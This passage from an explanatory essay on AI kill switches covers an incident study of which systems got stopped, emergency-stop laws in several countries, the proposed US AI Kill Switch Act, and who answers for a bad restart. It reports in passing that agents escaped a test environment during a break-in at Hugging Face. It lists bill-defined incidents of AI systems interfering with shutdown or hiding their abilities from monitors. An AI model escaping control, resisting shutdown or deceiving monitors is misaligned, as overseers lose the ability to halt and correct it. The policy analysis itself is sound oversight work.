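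The definition of a stop excludes withdrawing a system after it has done the harm. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. Perez counts this as a case without a stop, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

In the other 241 cases, something did stop the system:

| What stopped the system | Cases |
|---|---|
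| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Organisations made 87% of these stops, and a machine made the rest. The study is good evidence that someone usually has to decide to halt a system. It did not record which systems later ran again, how soon, or who allowed it, so it provides no evidence about how well people make restart decisions.

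In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but none existed, and Perez judged that 506 of those lacked legal authority, not technology. That result depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes and similar content. Perez counted them as legal gaps because nobody had a clear duty to remove them, but someone who thinks the main obstacle is detecting them would count many as technical.

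The pattern reverses for autonomous systems, where the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. This is weak evidence about software like the payments agent, because only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots.

The database also contains only reported incidents. If a company quietly stops a system before it does damage, the case will probably never appear, so the true share of dangerous systems that nobody stops may be well below 80%.

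The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Raw agreement can flatter the models, because two coders who nearly always answer "no stop" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for what had stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of cases. It was only 0.32 for feasibility.

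Perez settled the disagreements by rules fixed beforehand, and personally decided those that involved autonomous systems or physical harm. Settling the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%, so the main finding doesn't depend on how Perez settled them. Perez also reviewed 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and five needed correcting.

### Restart rules in other countries

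Of the forty instruments in Perez's survey, seven are binding, and only three of those provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running. These are the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law. The other four mostly apply to a service or its use. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can require a suspension, recall or reassessment.

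A reassessment would produce evidence for deciding whether to restart a system, but the Vietnamese law apparently doesn't require the system to pass one first. Like the other 39 instruments, it has no complete rule for restarting.

The PAUSE Act, a Californian bill that never became law, had a clearer rule. If someone using a companion chatbot credibly expressed a crisis for a second time within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had read the message in context and decided what to do. The bill therefore required a human key for a single conversation, but no system key. The moderator would also have worked for the operator, which might want the user back.

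Perez proposes that emergency orders to halt AI should state their reasons, the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. They should also expire after a short period unless the authority shows that they are still necessary. An expiry date protects a company from an order that officials have forgotten or can't justify, but a dangerous system could become free to run because an official missed a deadline. Expiry can protect the company without automatically freeing the system to run if it ends only the government's order and the system still has to pass the company's own restart gate.

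### The US AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The payments company would be too small to be covered, but the supplier of its model might be.

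These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
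- an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor;
- a loss of control, such as a system pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The maximum is about fifteen times the average daily revenue of a company just over the threshold, but about a seventh of the daily revenue of one with annual revenue of $50 billion.

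The bill sets no conditions for lifting an order and no expiry date. After a halt, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, which would help anyone who later had to decide on a restart. The company must also confirm that it has obeyed the order, and the department must verify that the system has stopped, but this check would not cover whether anyone had repaired it.

Suppose the company finds and repairs the fault on the tenth day. It is too late to ask the Secretary to reconsider, because the company had only 48 hours to do so. (The Secretary would then have had five days to reply, and silence would have counted as a refusal.) The company can still petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the court would probably consider whether the order was justified, not whether the repair works. The Secretary could presumably lift the order at any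 time, but the bill sets no test for doing so and no deadline for answering a company that asks.

Critics disagree about who should control an AI kill switch and whether it would be enough. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy, who wants companies, not any government, to control it. Under the bill, companies would operate the switch, but the government could order them to use it. Kennedy's opposition to government control is reasonable, since officials could halt a useful system on weak evidence, and the order would stay in force while the company asked for reconsideration. But a company with sole control can decide that its own incident doesn't justify using the switch, and it has a financial interest in that decision.

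Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and argued for continuous automated monitoring, while the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported switches under human control. These views are compatible, because a switch is useful only if someone notices the danger in time. The bill requires companies to report incidents within 15 days but not to monitor for them, so Gates has identified a gap in the bill more than a reason to reject it.

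Another concern is that regulation could slow American companies while Chinese ones continue. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Representative Ted Lieu replies that the bill would not dictate how anyone builds a model. Representative Brett Guthrie, who opposes a moratorium over the same concern, also supports a kill switch. Lieu's office quotes a supporter, Mark Beall, comparing the switch to the brakes that let cars go fast. Customers may well prefer agents that their suppliers can stop, but Beall's comparison is not evidence that they do.

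The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The testing exclusion arguably ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But that argument would not address the bill's limit to systems offered to others.

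The bill also requires little consideration of the harm a halt can do. The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what capabilities companies must have. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, with no express duty to check, for instance, which hospitals depend on the system.

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to a leadership post, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members took office in January.

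### Who answers for a bad restart

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on organisations, not on the person who oversees the system. The American bill would penalise companies that failed to maintain a switch or obey an order, but it wouldn't make anyone liable for the harm their AI did. Neither text settles how far a steward should be held responsible for a bad restart.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when such a system fails. This protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed is usually the one nearest to the accident, who may have had little control over what happened. Perez also reports an earlier term from Elish and Tim Hwang, "liability sponge".

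A steward could easily end up in this position. If the payments agent sends money to thieves, the record will show who approved the restart and when, but it may not show that the finance director phoned twice beforehand, or that the engineers had loosened the state check a month earlier to reduce false alarms. Investigators will find the steward's name first, and the company may be happy for them to look no further.

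Ben Green objects to the rules themselves. According to Perez, Green studied 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people cannot do the checking these policies rely on. The requirement therefore makes an algorithm look legitimate without making it safe. In the payments example, the company could assure its suppliers that a person approves every restart, and use that assurance to justify keeping an agent it should have withdrawn. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that a person's approval can be a weak safeguard.

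But abolishing the duty would leave the flawed agent in place, let the company restart it faster, and leave nobody with clear authority to refuse. Restarts also suit human review better than many of the tasks people do badly, because a steward may have hours to investigate a single case. Green's argument is a strong reason not to accept a bad system just because someone oversees it, but a weaker reason to run that system without oversight.

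Human review can also be worth having when it doesn't improve accuracy. Perez cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list several jobs a person in the loop might do, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity and being accountable. They want lawmakers to decide which job the person should do before requiring one. From January 2027, for example, Colorado will let consumers who suffer an adverse outcome request meaningful human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". This could let someone rejected by hiring software make their case to a person able to change the result. It wouldn't settle whether the software should keep running, which requires someone who can see many cases and has the power to halt it.

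The duty is probably worth keeping, provided that a signature never counts as proof of safety. The company should remain liable for a bad restart whether or not a steward approved it. Otherwise, getting a signature may cost it less than repairing the system. It should also have to show that its stewards refuse restarts when they should, for instance by testing them with planted requests.

A steward accountable for a decision needs the power, knowledge and self-control described earlier. Article 26's list of competence, training, authority and support is a good start, but it omits several things that matter if a restart goes wrong. The steward needs enough time and must be able to decline the decision when too tired or poorly informed, in which case the agent stays halted. The company must not punish an honest refusal. The steward also needs access to a record of what they saw and who pressured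 them. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short if a dispute begins a year later.

Responsibility should then depend on what went wrong. A fair division might look like this:

| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The steward had the time and the evidence but signed without reading | The steward |
| The steward had 200 requests to answer that day | The manager who set the workload |
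| An engineer left a known fault out of the request | The engineer |
| The state check passed an agent that someone had tampered with | The team that maintains the check |
| The steward refused, and someone restarted the agent by another route | The person who did so, and whoever left that route open |
| Everyone acted carefully, but a fault emerged that nobody could have foreseen | Nobody deserves blame, but the company should compensate the suppliers |

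Judging stewards by results alone would distort their decisions. Suppose a restart has a 1% chance of losing £1 million, an average loss of £10,000, while waiting another eight hours would certainly cost £40,000. The company would be right to restart, but a steward who would lose their job over a bad restart and face no penalty for a delay has a strong incentive to refuse.

Making the steward pay for the loss would be worse still, and few stewards could repay £1 million. The company should pay because it earns the profit from the agent and can insure against its failures. The steward should have to explain the decision, but should face discipline only for making it carelessly or dishonestly.
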